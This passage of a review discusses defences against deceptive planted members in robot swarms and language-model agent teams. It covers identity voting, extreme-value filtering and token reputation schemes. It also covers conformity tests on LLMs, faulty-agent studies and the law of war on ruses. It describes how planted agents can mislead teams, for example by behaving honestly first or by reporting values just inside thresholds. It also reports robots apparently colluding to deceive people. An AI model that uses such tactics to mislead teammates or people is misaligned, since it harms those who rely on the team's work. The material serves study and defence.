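messages, where log is the natural logarithm. For 99 per cent certainty about one sender, that is 21 messages if ε is 1/3 and 231 if ε is 0.1.

The *Crowd Vetting* method adds a vote:

1. Every robot broadcasts for r rounds. In each round, all the robots send one message to their neighbours.
2. Each robot adds up the scores and makes a provisional list of the neighbours it trusts.
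3. The robots send each other these lists.
4. To decide about robot j, robot i looks at the lists from neighbours that it provisionally trusts and that are also in contact with j. It goes with the majority, and a tie counts as trust.

Voting helps because the robots' mistakes are independent. If each provisional verdict has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority of five verdicts is wrong about 6 per cent of the time, and the majority of eleven about 1 per cent. Forged identities can send lists too, but they get few votes because most robots have already stopped trusting them by then. The method can therefore work even when forged identities far outnumber honest robots.

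### How many rounds the vote needs

Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues prove that a robot's final list is correct with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of rounds reaches

log(2Ln/(δε²τ)) / (τε²) + log(2eᵉd/τ) / ε²,

rounded up, plus one. Here L is the number of honest robots, n is the number of identities in total, d is the largest number of neighbours that any honest robot has, and e is about 2.718.

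τ measures how much the robots can help each other. The score for an honest robot and its neighbour is the number of honest robots in contact with both, including any honest robot in the pair, minus the number of dishonest robots in contact with both that have not forged any identities. τ is the lowest such score in the team. It is low in a chain of robots because neighbours have no other contacts in common, so voting hardly helps them. In a dense team τ is high, and the first part of the formula is close to zero.

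The researchers also prove that robots that don't share their opinions need a number of observations that grows with log(n)/ε². They simulated teams in which every robot could contact every other and ε was 1/3. For every ten honest robots, there were five dishonest ones that forged nothing and 100 identities that were either forged or belonged to the robots forging them. The table gives the number of rounds needed for the lists to have at least a 50% chance of being correct.

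| Honest robots | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 10 |
| 100 | 32 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 43 | 6 |

The proof gives a much more conservative estimate than the simulations. With the researchers' example values, the formula gives about 55, 40 and 39 rounds. It still correctly predicts that larger teams need fewer rounds when they share.

A real team wouldn't have most of the numbers in the formula, so the robots start with a few rounds, act on the resulting lists, and keep doubling the number of rounds in the background. Whenever a longer run produces a different list, they switch to it.

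### A target that tries to get away

Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues then tested the method on a flock of thirteen simulated robots following a target that moved at 2 metres per second. The robots used flocking rules based on Reynolds's, with an added vector towards the target. After ten seconds, an attacker took over three of the robots. Each invented a fake robot close to an honest one, and the honest robots moved aside to avoid colliding with it. Together, the three captured robots and three fake ones slowly pushed the honest robots away from the target.

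Because of the vote, the honest robots identified the forged ones in time, ignored them and stayed with the target, which could otherwise have escaped. The honest robots still had to steer around the three hacked ones, but three were too few to block enough of the space.

A faster attack would have been much harder to stop. In this simulation, the robots could drive at up to 4.5 metres per second and recover as long as the centre of the flock was within 1.5 metres of the target. The flock normally trailed the target by 0.67 metres, leaving a margin of 0.83 metres. If the attackers had driven the flock directly away from the target at full speed, the gap would have grown by 6.5 metres per second and used up that margin in about 0.13 seconds. A ten-round vote would have had to complete each round in 13 milliseconds. The published example is a single run with a slow attack, so it shows that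 the method can save a flock but not how often it would.

### A real robot passes the check

The confederates of the 2020 simulations would pass every test described so far, because each is one real robot with one radio and one name, and is where it appears to be. Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues call such a dishonest robot a "hidden adversary". In their model, its messages score as well as an honest robot's, and the method counts as successful if it finds all the forged identities and the robots that forged them. As the team collects more evidence, it becomes more certain that the confederate is genuine.

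Hidden adversaries can also vote, either to vouch for forged identities or to accuse honest robots. The proof requires τ to be above zero, so honest robots must outnumber hidden adversaries among the shared contacts of every such pair. If they don't, a robot may have no way to tell whether an accused neighbour is honest.

The team could vote on behaviour instead of identity. Each robot would judge whether a neighbour's movements looked normal, as Wenger and colleagues' detector does, and share its verdict. These votes would help most when the robots had seen the suspect at different times or from different places. Voting works in *Crowd Vetting* because each robot receives its own signal, with its own errors. If twenty robots watch a confederate make the same normal-looking move, they are all likely to make the same mistake, and their combined vote may be little more reliable than one robot's.

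### Acting before the evidence is in

A team often has to move before it has finished checking its members. An earlier method made the robots wait while they collected evidence. Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, let them start at once but hold on to their own starting values until they are more certain. At each step, a robot calculates

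new value = λ × starting value + (1 − λ) × average of its current value and its trusted neighbours' values.

A robot trusts a neighbour as long as the neighbour's scores have averaged at least ½ so far. When the robot updates its heading, it gives weight λ to its starting heading and the remaining weight to the average with its trusted neighbours. λ starts high and falls towards zero as evidence builds up. Suppose a robot's starting heading is 10°, and the average with its trusted neighbours is 30° because one of them is a forgery. If λ is 0.8, the robot turns only to 14°. If it still trusts the forgery when λ has fallen to 0.1, it turns to 28°.

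The designer has to choose how quickly λ falls. A slower fall brings the robots closer to the value they would have reached without any attackers, but they take longer to agree. Ballotta and colleagues prove that the honest robots will reach agreement if they could do so on their own and the scores are right on average. Their proof works without a limit on the number of attackers. They tested the method in simulations of vehicle convoys with forged members.

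This improves speed but does not change the confederate's position. A robot with a genuine radio signal scores above ½ on average, so its teammates give it full weight as λ falls.

### Dropping the extremes

Another approach limits the influence of dishonest robots without identifying them. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse an averaging rule called W-MSR, which assumes only that there are at most F bad robots. At each step, a robot compares its neighbours' values with its own. It drops the F highest values above its own and the F lowest values below it. If there are fewer than F values on one side, it drops all the values on that side. It then averages the remaining values with its own.

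Suppose a robot has a heading of 10°, its four honest neighbours have headings of 6°, 8°, 12° and 14°, and F is 1. Without a confederate, the robot drops 6° and 14° and averages 8°, 10° and 12°, so it stays at 10°.

Now a confederate joins and shows 90°. An ordinary average of all six headings would be 23.3°. Under W-MSR, the robot drops 90° and 6°, and the average of the remaining 8°, 10°, 12° and 14° is 11°. If the confederate shows 14° instead, the robot drops 6° and one of the two 14s and again gets 11°. Either way, the confederate raises the average by 1°. The rule discards only one high value here, so when it drops the 90°, the honest 14° stays in.

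The effect doesn't necessarily build up. If these six robots are the whole team and can all see each other, a confederate that shows 90° forever makes the other five settle on 11° instead of 10°. Under the alignment rule, a confederate that stayed in view and kept showing 90° would eventually have turned them almost to 90°.

W-MSR keeps every honest robot's value within the range of the honest robots' starting values, here 6° to 14°. Any heading above the highest honest one must come from a bad robot, and there are at most F bad robots, so the rule drops all such headings. The same applies at the lower end. In *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*, Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022) checked this result and LeBlanc's main theorem with a program that verifies each step of a proof. They had to supply some missing steps and tidy up the theorem's wording, but the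 theorem held.

### How well connected the team must be

Staying within the honest range doesn't guarantee that the robots will agree. LeBlanc and colleagues describe two groups of four robots, where each robot is in contact with the rest of its own group and two members of the other. Suppose one group faces 0°, the other faces 40°, and F is 2. Each robot sees exactly two headings that differ from its own and drops both, so no robot ever turns, even though the team has no bad robots.

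To prevent this, some robots need enough neighbours outside their own group that the rule can't discard them all. For any two groups with no members in common, either every robot in one of the groups must have at least F + 1 neighbours outside its own group, or at least F + 1 robots across the two groups must have that many neighbours outside their own group. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that W-MSR always brings the honest robots to agreement if the network meets this condition, and that it can fail otherwise. The theorem assumes that the network stays fixed and that each bad robot shows the same value to everyone.

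In *Resilient Flocking for Mobile Robot Teams*, Saulnier, Saldaña and colleagues applied W-MSR to moving robots, which gain and lose contacts as they travel. They used a related condition that also covers bad robots that tell different neighbours different things. For any two separate groups, at least one must have a member with 2F + 1 neighbours outside that group. Even if every robot is in contact with all the others, a team of n robots can meet this condition only when 2F + 1 is at most n/2, rounded up. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) confirms that no network can do better. The team therefore needs at least 4F + 1 members. With a leader and two confederates, F is 3, so the team would need at least 13 members.

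Checking the condition directly takes too much computation for a large team on the move. Saulnier and colleagues instead track a simpler number, the algebraic connectivity, which rises as the network gains links. Keeping it above 4F is enough to meet the condition. When it is too low, the robots move closer together before they do anything else.

They simulated 20 robots with a dishonest one in the middle, where it had the most influence:

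- With F set to 2 and two dishonest robots that reported constant headings, the honest robots agreed on a heading within their own original range.
- With F set to 1 and a dishonest robot that kept changing its reported heading, they did so again.
- When the researchers replaced W-MSR with ordinary averaging, every robot ended up with the dishonest robot's heading.
- When they kept W-MSR but let the algebraic connectivity fall to 2, half the safe level, the dishonest robot won again. The team had started with enough links but lost them as it moved.

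The simulated dishonest robots lied about their headings but moved as the team had agreed. Saulnier and colleagues justify this by arguing that a team can easily detect devious movement using earlier methods. The confederates in the 2020 simulations are a counterexample, since they mislead by moving and the marks cannot detect the deception. The robots also need an accurate figure for the whole team's connectivity, and dishonest members could distort that figure.

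Forged identities can also defeat W-MSR, because one attacker can forge more than F of them, whatever F is. Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues describe a team of 12 real robots and 2 forged ones. The network of 14 seemed well enough connected to resist one attacker, but the 12 real robots weren't connected well enough to resist any. With F set to 1, the robots dropped one forged value and followed the other. When they voted out the forgeries first, they agreed on the right answer. Checking identities and dropping extreme values therefore work better together than either does alone.

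### When the honest robots are undecided

The guarantee that the result stays within the honest robots' range is most useful when those robots nearly agree. If their headings run from 6° to 14°, a confederate can shift the result by a few degrees at most. If they run from 0° to 90°, the guarantee allows any heading in between, and a confederate that wants the team to go to 70° never has to show an extreme value. The marks in the 2020 simulations were moving in all directions before the leader arrived, so their range would not have excluded any heading.

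The rule also discards the headings of honest robots that have learned something. If one scout finds work at 90° and heads there, its neighbours drop its heading as they would a confederate's. With F set to 1, at least two scouts have to go the same way before their neighbours take that heading into account.

### Discounting robots that move fast

Nobody has tested an equivalent of W-MSR for marks that follow after counting fast robots, but the 2020 rules suggest that a mark could subtract F from its count before comparing the result with its threshold. This has the same effect as raising every threshold by F.

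If F is 3, the hard-to-persuade group's thresholds rise from 1 to 7 up to 4 to 10. A leader and two confederates make only three fast robots, so they recruit nobody. If F is 2, the lowest threshold is 3, and the same three deceivers can start the cascade. If every robot can see every other, the number moving then rises from 3 to 4, 6, 10 and finally 15, the whole group. In theory, then, setting F one below the number of deceivers gives no protection, though it might still help in practice. Three deceivers would be as close to the raised thresholds as a lone leader was to the original ones, and in the simulations a lone leader usually delivered none of the hard-to-persuade group.

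This also slows the response to real alarms. Suppose each of twelve robots independently notices a fire at a random moment, after ten minutes on average. The first would notice it after about 50 seconds, and with the original thresholds, its departure could be enough to start the others moving. With F at 3, at least four robots must be moving before anyone follows, and the fourth would notice the fire only after about 3 minutes 50 seconds. An honest leader with two quick followers would also get no response, and Chen and Arkin's barrier has the same drawback for honest groups.

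A team could reduce this loss by discounting only the robots it has reason to doubt, which requires a record of how each robot has behaved.

### Paying to be heard

Volker Strobel, Marco Dorigo and their colleagues keep such a record on a blockchain, a shared log that every robot stores and no single robot can rewrite. Zakir and colleagues describe how it works in a swarm that estimates how much of a floor is white. A robot must deposit tokens to submit an estimate. If the estimate is within 10 percentage points of the swarm's current average, the robot earns tokens; otherwise, it gets nothing. A robot that keeps submitting false estimates eventually runs out of tokens and can't submit any more.

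The method worked when the swarm started out honest. Zakir and colleagues began with eight honest robots and added one every two minutes that always reported no white. The swarm still arrived at the correct figure of 25 per cent. The method failed when half of the original eight were dishonest, because the false reports pulled the average towards zero and made honest newcomers that reported 25 per cent look like the outliers.

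A deceiver can also use the published cut-off to work out how far below the average it can report and still earn tokens. Some of the dishonest robots reported 9 points below the average each time. If the average is 25 per cent, a report of 16 per cent earns tokens and lowers the average, so the next report can be lower still. The confederate that shows 14° instead of 90° uses the same tactic.

The voting scheme by Zakir and colleagues has no published cut-off to exploit, because each robot applies its own private test. The researchers tested its probation period by repeatedly adding dishonest robots to an honest swarm of twelve, with two more joining for every robot the swarm expelled. With a one-estimate probation, the dishonest robots took over completely in some runs. With a ten-estimate probation, their share still peaked at 80 per cent, but it fell below a third in the last 15 minutes,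 after the researchers had stopped adding new ones. The swarm also expelled honest robots by mistake, especially when the dishonest ones reported values close to the average. Losing too many honest robots can stop the blockchain from recording anything.

Token systems, like probation, can reward a deceiver that behaves well at first. In *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024), robots combined what each had learned into a shared model and earned tokens for useful contributions. Dishonest robots that began by contributing honestly collected more tokens than the honest ones, most clearly when there were at least three of them. Once they held a majority of the tokens, they could have turned against the others. *Swarm Oracle* (2025), a system run on 12 physical robots, also lowers the reputation of robots that stop taking part. A confederate in such a swarm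 would lose reputation by staying inactive, but could keep it by doing honest work.

Strobel's robots can check each other's reports against the floor tiles. But when a robot sets off across a yard, its teammates can't check its choice until they arrive. A confederate could report every tile correctly for months and then lead the team away once. To catch it, a log would have to record where each robot had led the others and whether they found anything there, and the first entry against the confederate would appear only after the deception had worked.

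## Planted members in teams of language-model agents

In many teams of software agents, and in some newer robot teams, the members coordinate by writing messages to each other. Each member runs a large language model, a program that learned to predict text and writes replies to the text it receives, including its teammates' messages. A confederate can therefore influence the team without moving, for example by giving a wrong answer or reporting something that isn't there.

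In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch tested how far planted group members could sway a person's answers. He put one real participant in a group with seven paid confederates and asked everyone which of three lines matched a fourth. People who did the task alone made almost no errors. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the confederates all gave the same wrong answer before the participant spoke, and participants went along with them about a third of the time. About a quarter of the participants never did. Two or three confederates had much more effect than one, but adding more made little difference. When one confederate gave the right answer, conformity fell to about 5 per cent. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the test with five confederates and found an error rate of 33 per cent, which fell to 25 per cent when participants could earn money for correct answers.

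### Six scripted peers

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built a similar test for language models, called BenchForm. It has 3,299 multiple-choice questions on logic and language. The tested model answers last, after it has read the answers of six scripted agents. There are five set-ups:

- *Alone*: the model answers without any peers.
- *Correct guidance*: the peers all give the right answer.
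- *Wrong guidance*: the peers all give the same wrong answer.
- *Trust*: the peers answer correctly for five rounds, then all give the same wrong answer.
- *Doubt*: the peers answer wrongly for five rounds, then all give the right answer.

Nobody tells the model which answers were right. Weng and colleagues tested 11 models, all now old. The table shows the percentage of questions that the largest model in each of five families answered correctly alone but wrongly with peers.

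| Model | Wrong guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3 | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2 | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |

Four of the five models were easier to mislead when the peers had first built up a good record. The probation and token schemes for robot swarms have the same weakness.

The doubt column differs in that the peers were right in the final round and the model erred by disagreeing with them. Weng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to distrust the group, but the earlier wrong answers may simply have confused the models. Testing the models with the same five rounds of wrong answers, then a final round with no peer answers, would have separated the two explanations.

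Smaller models conformed more. The smallest Qwen2 model in the test followed wrong guidance on 95 per cent of the questions it could answer alone, compared with 29 per cent for the largest.

The researchers then had some of the six peers dissent. When only three still agreed, Llama 3's doubt rate fell from 70 to 33 per cent, and the first dissenter made the most difference, as in Asch's experiments. Dissent had the opposite effect on Qwen2, with a single dissenter raising its trust rate from about 30 to 40 per cent.

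Weng and colleagues tried two remedies for conformity on Llama 3 and Qwen2. Telling the models to think independently reduced conformity in all four set-ups with peers, including correct guidance, so the models also accepted less help from peers that were right. Asking the models to check their answers again halved Llama 3's trust and doubt rates, but it raised Qwen2's trust rate from 30.5 to 45 per cent because Qwen2 often replaced its own answer with the majority's when it reconsidered.

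### The same test on newer models

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 models with seven peers that all gave the same wrong answer. On average, the models switched to that answer 13.3 per cent of the time, and 6.7 per cent when they wrote out their reasoning first. One small model switched 41 per cent of the time without reasoning, and none of the others switched more than 17 per cent of the time.

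The rate also depended on whether the peers belonged to the model's group. It rose to 16.7 per cent when the prompt described them as members of the same group and fell to 7.6 per cent when they belonged to another. Even with meaningless labels, a model assigned to "Group Blue" followed a unanimous "Group Green" only 4.2 per cent of the time. A confederate that passes as a teammate therefore has more influence than an outsider who gives the same answer.

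One correct peer reduced conformity in Asch's experiments, but a correct peer from the same group made no significant difference to these models. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the correct peer from the other, conformity rose to 21.4 per cent. Labelling the wrong peers "safety-aligned" raised conformity from 13.3 to 19.6 per cent, although nothing in the prompt supported the label. Soffer and colleagues recommend collecting each agent's answer before it sees the others' and checking agents' identities independently.

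*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six leading commercial models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled in the blank in a sentence 100 times to show which words it preferred. It then chose from two of the candidate words and two fillers, first alone and then after reading that other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

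When participants used a word that the model had sometimes used, one participant raised the word's share of the answers by 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by 49. Most of the increase came with the first five. If the model had never used the word but it meant nearly the same as the model's favourite, ten participants raised its share by 30 points. A word with a very different meaning gained nothing. People are less consistent in rejecting answers far from their own. Asch made the confederates' error as large as seven inches, and some subjects still went along with it.

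The 49 points can't be compared with Asch's one third, because several words fit each blank and a model that switches between them hasn't made a mistake. The result still suggests how a planted member could work. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou point out that a few agents might move a model a long way through a series of small, plausible steps. They didn't test such a series, but a confederate that shows a flock 14° instead of 90° uses the same idea.

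### A softer threshold

Language models that see only each other's choices can behave much like the marks in a con. In Magistrali and Shani's *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), 12 agents running a small Llama model decided whether to pass a security alert to a human or close it. They met in random pairs, and each remembered its last five encounters. The researchers then replaced some of them with planted agents that always closed the alert.

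These agents responded gradually, whereas a mark has a sharp threshold. In runs without planted agents, each additional closing that an agent remembered changed that agent's probability of closing the alert by at most about 18 percentage points.

From that response, Magistrali and Shani predicted what planted agents would do before adding any. Suppose the honest agents close the alert with average probability m, and k of the N agents are planted. The chance that a remembered choice is a closing is then roughly

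((N − k)m + k) / N.

With 4 planted agents out of 12 and m = 0.65, this is 0.77. The predicted m is the value that stays the same after the honest agents respond to what they remember, much as the riot in Granovetter's model settles where F(r) = r. For two, four and five planted agents, the predicted averages were 59.9, 65.4 and 68.0 per cent, and the measured averages were 60.6, 65.8 and 68.5 per cent.

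Going from two planted agents to five added only about 8 points and caused no sudden cascade. When the researchers replaced six planted agents with honest ones, average behaviour returned to near its original level, even after 30 rounds of pressure. These agents had a reason to conform, though, because their instructions rewarded them for matching their partners.

With a different alert, planted agents raised the honest agents' probability of closing it by 21 percentage points when agents saw only each other's choices, but had almost no effect when agents could also read the honest agents' one-sentence reasons. When half the agents were planted, at least three quarters of the honest agents eventually kept closing the alert even with reasons visible, though the reasons seemed to delay this.

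A planted minority can also disrupt a team without winning anyone over. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making 10 per cent of the agents stubborn hardly moved the average opinion in most groups, but it stopped them from agreeing. With one small model, the share of runs that ended in consensus fell from 90.7 to 16.7 per cent. A deceiver could use this to stall a team, but not to send it to a particular place.

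### Chains, equals and judges

The damage from a misleading member also depends on how the team divides its work. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six existing systems. The teams wrote code, solved maths problems, translated sentences and judged texts. The faulty agent did its normal job but added errors meant to be hard to notice.

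Teams that worked in a chain, with each agent passing its output to the next, lost 23.7 per cent of their performance on average. Teams of equals that discussed the work lost 10.5 per cent. Hierarchical teams, in which one agent supervised others that talked among themselves, lost 5.5 per cent. Huang and colleagues suggest that the supervising agent did well because it saw several versions of the same answer and could reject the bad one. The paper's conclusion gives higher losses for hierarchical teams, 12.1 and 9.2 per cent for its two ways of introducing errors, but still ranks them as the most resilient.

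The researchers tested only two systems of each type, so the structure may not explain the whole difference. The faulty agent in the main tests was also always a worker, such as a coder or a debater. When the researchers corrupted an agent that assigned tasks in two of the other systems, performance fell further than when they corrupted a worker. A hierarchy could therefore be the worst structure if the confederate is in charge.

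The researchers recovered most of the performance lost to a faulty member by telling every agent to challenge the others' work and adding an inspector that read and corrected each message. One chain of three agents solved 76.2 per cent of its programming problems with no faulty member, 43.3 per cent with one, and 75 per cent with one faulty member and both additions. The inspector's role would be attractive to a confederate, since the inspector can rewrite everything the other agents read.

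The advice to use a hierarchy assumes that the pattern of links matters, and two papers from October 2026 disagree about that in their titles. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, the pattern explained almost none of the variation in where a group's opinions ended up. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* starts every agent with the same one of two words and looks for the smallest share of stubborn agents that makes the group switch to the other word in at least half the runs. The stubborn agents are placed in the best-connected positions, the worst-connected ones or at random. The difference in tasks may explain some of the disagreement, because an agent that gives up one of two words has to adopt the other, while opinions on a scale can scatter.

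### Robots that report in words

The little evidence from robots comes from simulations, and no one seems to have planted a confederate among physical robots run by language models.

The closest test is in the perimeter-defence simulation by Ullah and colleagues. In some runs, one of the four defenders reported a false position for an intruder. When a single commander assigned all the tasks, intruders got through 12 percentage points more often in these runs than in runs on a perfect network. The increase was 5 points when the defenders bid for tasks in an auction, and 3 points when each defender chose its own tasks. With 60 runs per team, all three increases could be due to chance.

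The commander accepted at least one false report in 55 of its 60 runs. Hierarchies succeeded in Huang's study, but the judges at the top could compare several answers to the same question. A commander may have only one robot's report of where an intruder is.

Giving the commander a better model made a much clearer difference. With false reports, intruders got past a commander running a cheap model in 22 of 60 runs, and past one running GPT-6.1 Sol in 4. Without false reports, they got past the cheap model in 15 runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 8, so GPT-6.1 Sol's advantage came partly from better planning in general.

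The false reports in this test were about an intruder's location. Unlike the confederates in the 2020 simulations, no defender tried to lead the team to a place the defender had chosen.

### Asking for evidence

A mark that sees enough fast robots can only follow them, whereas a language-model agent can ask why they are going or propose an inspection first. Khalid and Min (2026), in *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems*, built this kind of inspection into a simulated warehouse. A message that claims to come from a safety authority reports obstacles that don't exist, and the language model in charge accepts it as true. A separate module then sends a few robots to inspect the places that matter, because the new routes would conflict if every robot changed course. Robots that would reach a supposed obstacle too soon take a detour, and the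 rest keep to their routes. Khalid and Min report that this limited the disruption.

The false claim in that study came from outside the team, but the same check would work against a confederate in the yard. If the confederate announced work at the far fence, the team could send one robot to look, and a false claim would waste only that robot's time instead of everyone's. The confederate might volunteer to inspect, so the team would have to choose the inspector carefully.

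Asking for reasons is less reliable than going to look, since a confederate can give reasons too. Huang and colleagues cite work by Amayuelas and others in which an agent's skill at persuasion decided whether it could mislead a debate. In Huang and colleagues' own tests, agents that had found a fault in some code accepted the same code once it had a comment claiming the fault was fixed. A robot that only counts movers doesn't read comments, so it can't be misled in this way.

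A model's explanation of why it changed its answer is also poor evidence of what influenced it. Weng and colleagues asked two models to explain answers they had changed to match the group or, in the doubt set-up, to go against it. Llama 3's explanations cited the others' influence in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2's did so in only 7 of 260. Comparing Qwen2's answers from before and after it read the others' messages would be a better test of whether a planted member had swayed it.

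## Ethics and the law of war

The Georgia Tech researchers suggested using misdirection in sport and military operations, where people accept some kinds of deception. A footballer may feint left and run right, but may not wear the other team's shirt and call for the ball. A confederate robot's deception is closer to the second kind, because the robot works by passing as a member of the other team. Whether that is acceptable depends on who loses by it and, in war, on what the robot pretends to be.

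### Arkin's position

In his 2019 abstract on team misdirection, Arkin wrote that the benefits were "clearly apparent" to the deceiving team and that the ethical questions were "quite real". He didn't say which uses he would accept. In *Misdirection and Counter-deception in Robot Teams* (2022), he repeated both points and added that few researchers on robot deception had considered its ethical consequences.

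He set out the arguments more fully in an opinion piece, *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (Technology and Society, 2018). He treats deception in war as widely accepted, citing Sun Tzu, Machiavelli and a United States Army field manual on the subject. In IEEE Spectrum's *Robots Learn Deceptive Behaviors from Squirrels*, he describes one defensive military use, in which robots guarding ammunition or supplies change their patrols when an enemy is near.

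Arkin sees dangers in robot deception outside war. Kant held that lying is wrong whatever it achieves, while a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, might let a rescue robot deceive a panicking person to keep them alive. Arkin doesn't choose between these views. He wrote that researchers had no guidelines on robot deception, and he co-chaired a committee of the engineering body IEEE that drafted recommendations on deception by artificial agents.

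Both arguments are about lies told to people. A mark is a machine, so it is hard to see how a confederate could wrong it. The deception harms the marks' owners and anyone who relies on the robots' work. An opposing army or football team expects tricks and can prepare for them, but a hospital whose delivery robots are lured away has not agreed to a contest.

### Publishing an attack

One objection is that this research helps attackers. The 2020 paper shows how many confederates to use and which of two settings makes them effective. Arkin asked how anyone could ensure that robot deception is used only in the context it was designed for, but left the question open.

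Arkin's laboratory replies that it studies how to mislead teams partly to work out countermeasures. Its record supports this, since Chen and Arkin tested their blocking robots on the previous year's deceivers, which they couldn't have done without a working attack. The weakness was also fairly easy to see, because anyone who read that robots follow fast-moving robots could think of planting one.

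But a defence doesn't always follow so soon. Sanghvi and colleagues published their attack on surveillance swarms in 2017, and Wenger and colleagues published a detector for a related attack eight years later. Publishing a defence can also help an attacker, who can learn from it that the blocking robots expect a group to move in a straight line.

The risk from publication seems small for now, because the attacks depend on details of the marks' programs that a real opponent would keep secret. The risk would grow if many teams ran the same published software.

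### Two robots that seemed to collude

Another objection is that deception reduces trust in robots. Wagner and Arkin (2009) acknowledged that people may judge a robot that deceives too often to be unreliable or malicious. They also argued that a robot that can't deceive may lack survival skills in a conflict, so they worked on an algorithm to recognise the situations that justify deception. Such an algorithm would do little to protect trust if people who had met one dishonest robot became suspicious of all the others.

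*Scammed By Robots* (Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel, 2025) tested whether that happens. Forty-eight people, with an average age of 23, played ten rounds of "Find the Lady" on a tablet. In each round, the participant bet a chocolate coin on which of three shuffled cards was the ace. Two robots that looked like desk lamps sat at the table. The "Dealer" moved as if shuffling the cards and played against the participant. The "Advisor" recommended a card by pressing one of three buttons. Neither robot spoke, and a researcher controlled both from outside the room.

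The researchers divided the participants into two groups, balanced by gender and existing attitudes to robots. For one group, the Advisor was right in all ten rounds. For the other, it played the outside man in the three-shell game. It was right nine times and then wrong in the last round, which was double or nothing, so the participants lost all their coins. The two robots then turned to each other and made the same cheerful up-and-down movement.

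In interviews, 18 of the 24 losing participants talked about the robots' intentions. Sixteen said the Advisor had worked with the Dealer to deceive them, and the other two thought the Advisor had made a mistake.

The losing group also had more negative attitudes to robots in general, on all three parts of a standard questionnaire. The differences were clear for interacting with robots and for robots' influence on society (both p < 0.001), and weaker for emotions in dealing with robots (p = 0.03). Of the 20 losing participants who discussed robots in general, 15 were negative, compared with 1 of 22 in the other group.

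The losing group also rated the Advisor as less warm and placed the two robots closer together in a diagram of their relationships. Heimann Saadon and colleagues report p = 0.05 for both, but their test statistics give about 0.08 and 0.06 on the usual two-sided test, so these findings are less certain.

The experiment doesn't show how much anyone's attitude changed, because participants filled in this questionnaire only after the game. Some of the gap may come from the winners, a few of whom said the game had made them trust robots more. The experiment also doesn't separate the influence of the apparent collusion from that of losing. A third group that lost because of the Advisor's bad advice, but saw no celebration afterwards, would have helped separate them. The researchers warn that the effect may be temporary.

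The study still gives the objection some support, since even a short game with two lamps affected what people said about robots in general. The evidence about confederates is only indirect, because they deceive other robots. People who heard that some robots secretly work for an opponent might become warier of the robots around them, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Ruses, perfidy and enemy emblems

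The main rules on deception in war come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions and applies to international armed conflicts.

- Article 37(2) permits *ruses*, which mislead an enemy without breaking any other rule of the law of war. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation.
- Article 37(1) forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by *perfidy*. Perfidy means leading an adversary to believe that the law of war protects him, or obliges him to protect someone else, with the intention of betraying that belief. Pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian are examples.
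- Article 39(2) forbids using the enemy's flags, military emblems, insignia or uniforms during an attack, or to "shield, favour, protect or impede military operations".

An army might plant an unmarked ground robot among the enemy's patrol robots to lure them away from a gate. The robot would drive off fast, falsely signaling that a teammate has somewhere to go. This looks like an ordinary ruse because the signal has nothing to do with legal protection. It would probably remain one even if soldiers followed the patrol into an ambush and died, because they would not have been misled about who the law protects.

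If the ambush destroyed only robots, the perfidy rule wouldn't apply. *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict* (Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis, 2015) points out that the rule doesn't cover destroying military objects such as buildings or cars, even by treacherous means.

### What the robot may wear

If the robot were painted with the enemy's insignia, however, Article 39(2) would forbid its use in the attack, even if nobody was hurt. Case Matrix Network cites a Red Cross commentary that extends the ban to preparations for an attack, which would include luring the guards away. If the misuse leads to death or serious injury, it is also a war crime under the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, according to CJAD's *Improper use of the military insignia and uniform of the enemy*.

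Lawyers disagree about how far Article 39(2) reaches when no attack follows. The Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), by Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, describes a narrow reading that bans the use of enemy indicators only when it supports an attack, and a broad one that also bans using them to shield or assist other operations. Using a robot in enemy insignia just to waste a patrol's time would be lawful under the narrow reading but not the broad one. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War*, a Ukrainian drone pilot describes Russian forces wearing Ukrainian uniforms while attacking his unit's positions, which both readings would forbid.

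A confederate may not need insignia, because the marks in the 2020 study judged other robots by movement alone. CCDCOE's *Misuse of established indicators*, part of an online guide to cyber law, treats emblems of nationality as visual objects that show a connection to a state, and a robot's shape and way of moving don't seem to qualify. Henderson and colleagues also cite a commentary under which an army may use captured vehicles once it has removed the enemy's national markings. An army could therefore capture a robot, remove its markings and send it back to its old team.

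The law is less clear on radio signals. Price (2020), a US Marine Corps lawyer, notes that an army may use the enemy's codes and passwords, because each side is expected to guard its own. A secret key copied from a captured robot seems similar to a password. But Kwik and Wiese report disagreement over whether digital identifiers such as network addresses count as protected indicators. A signal that named a robot's army might raise the same question.

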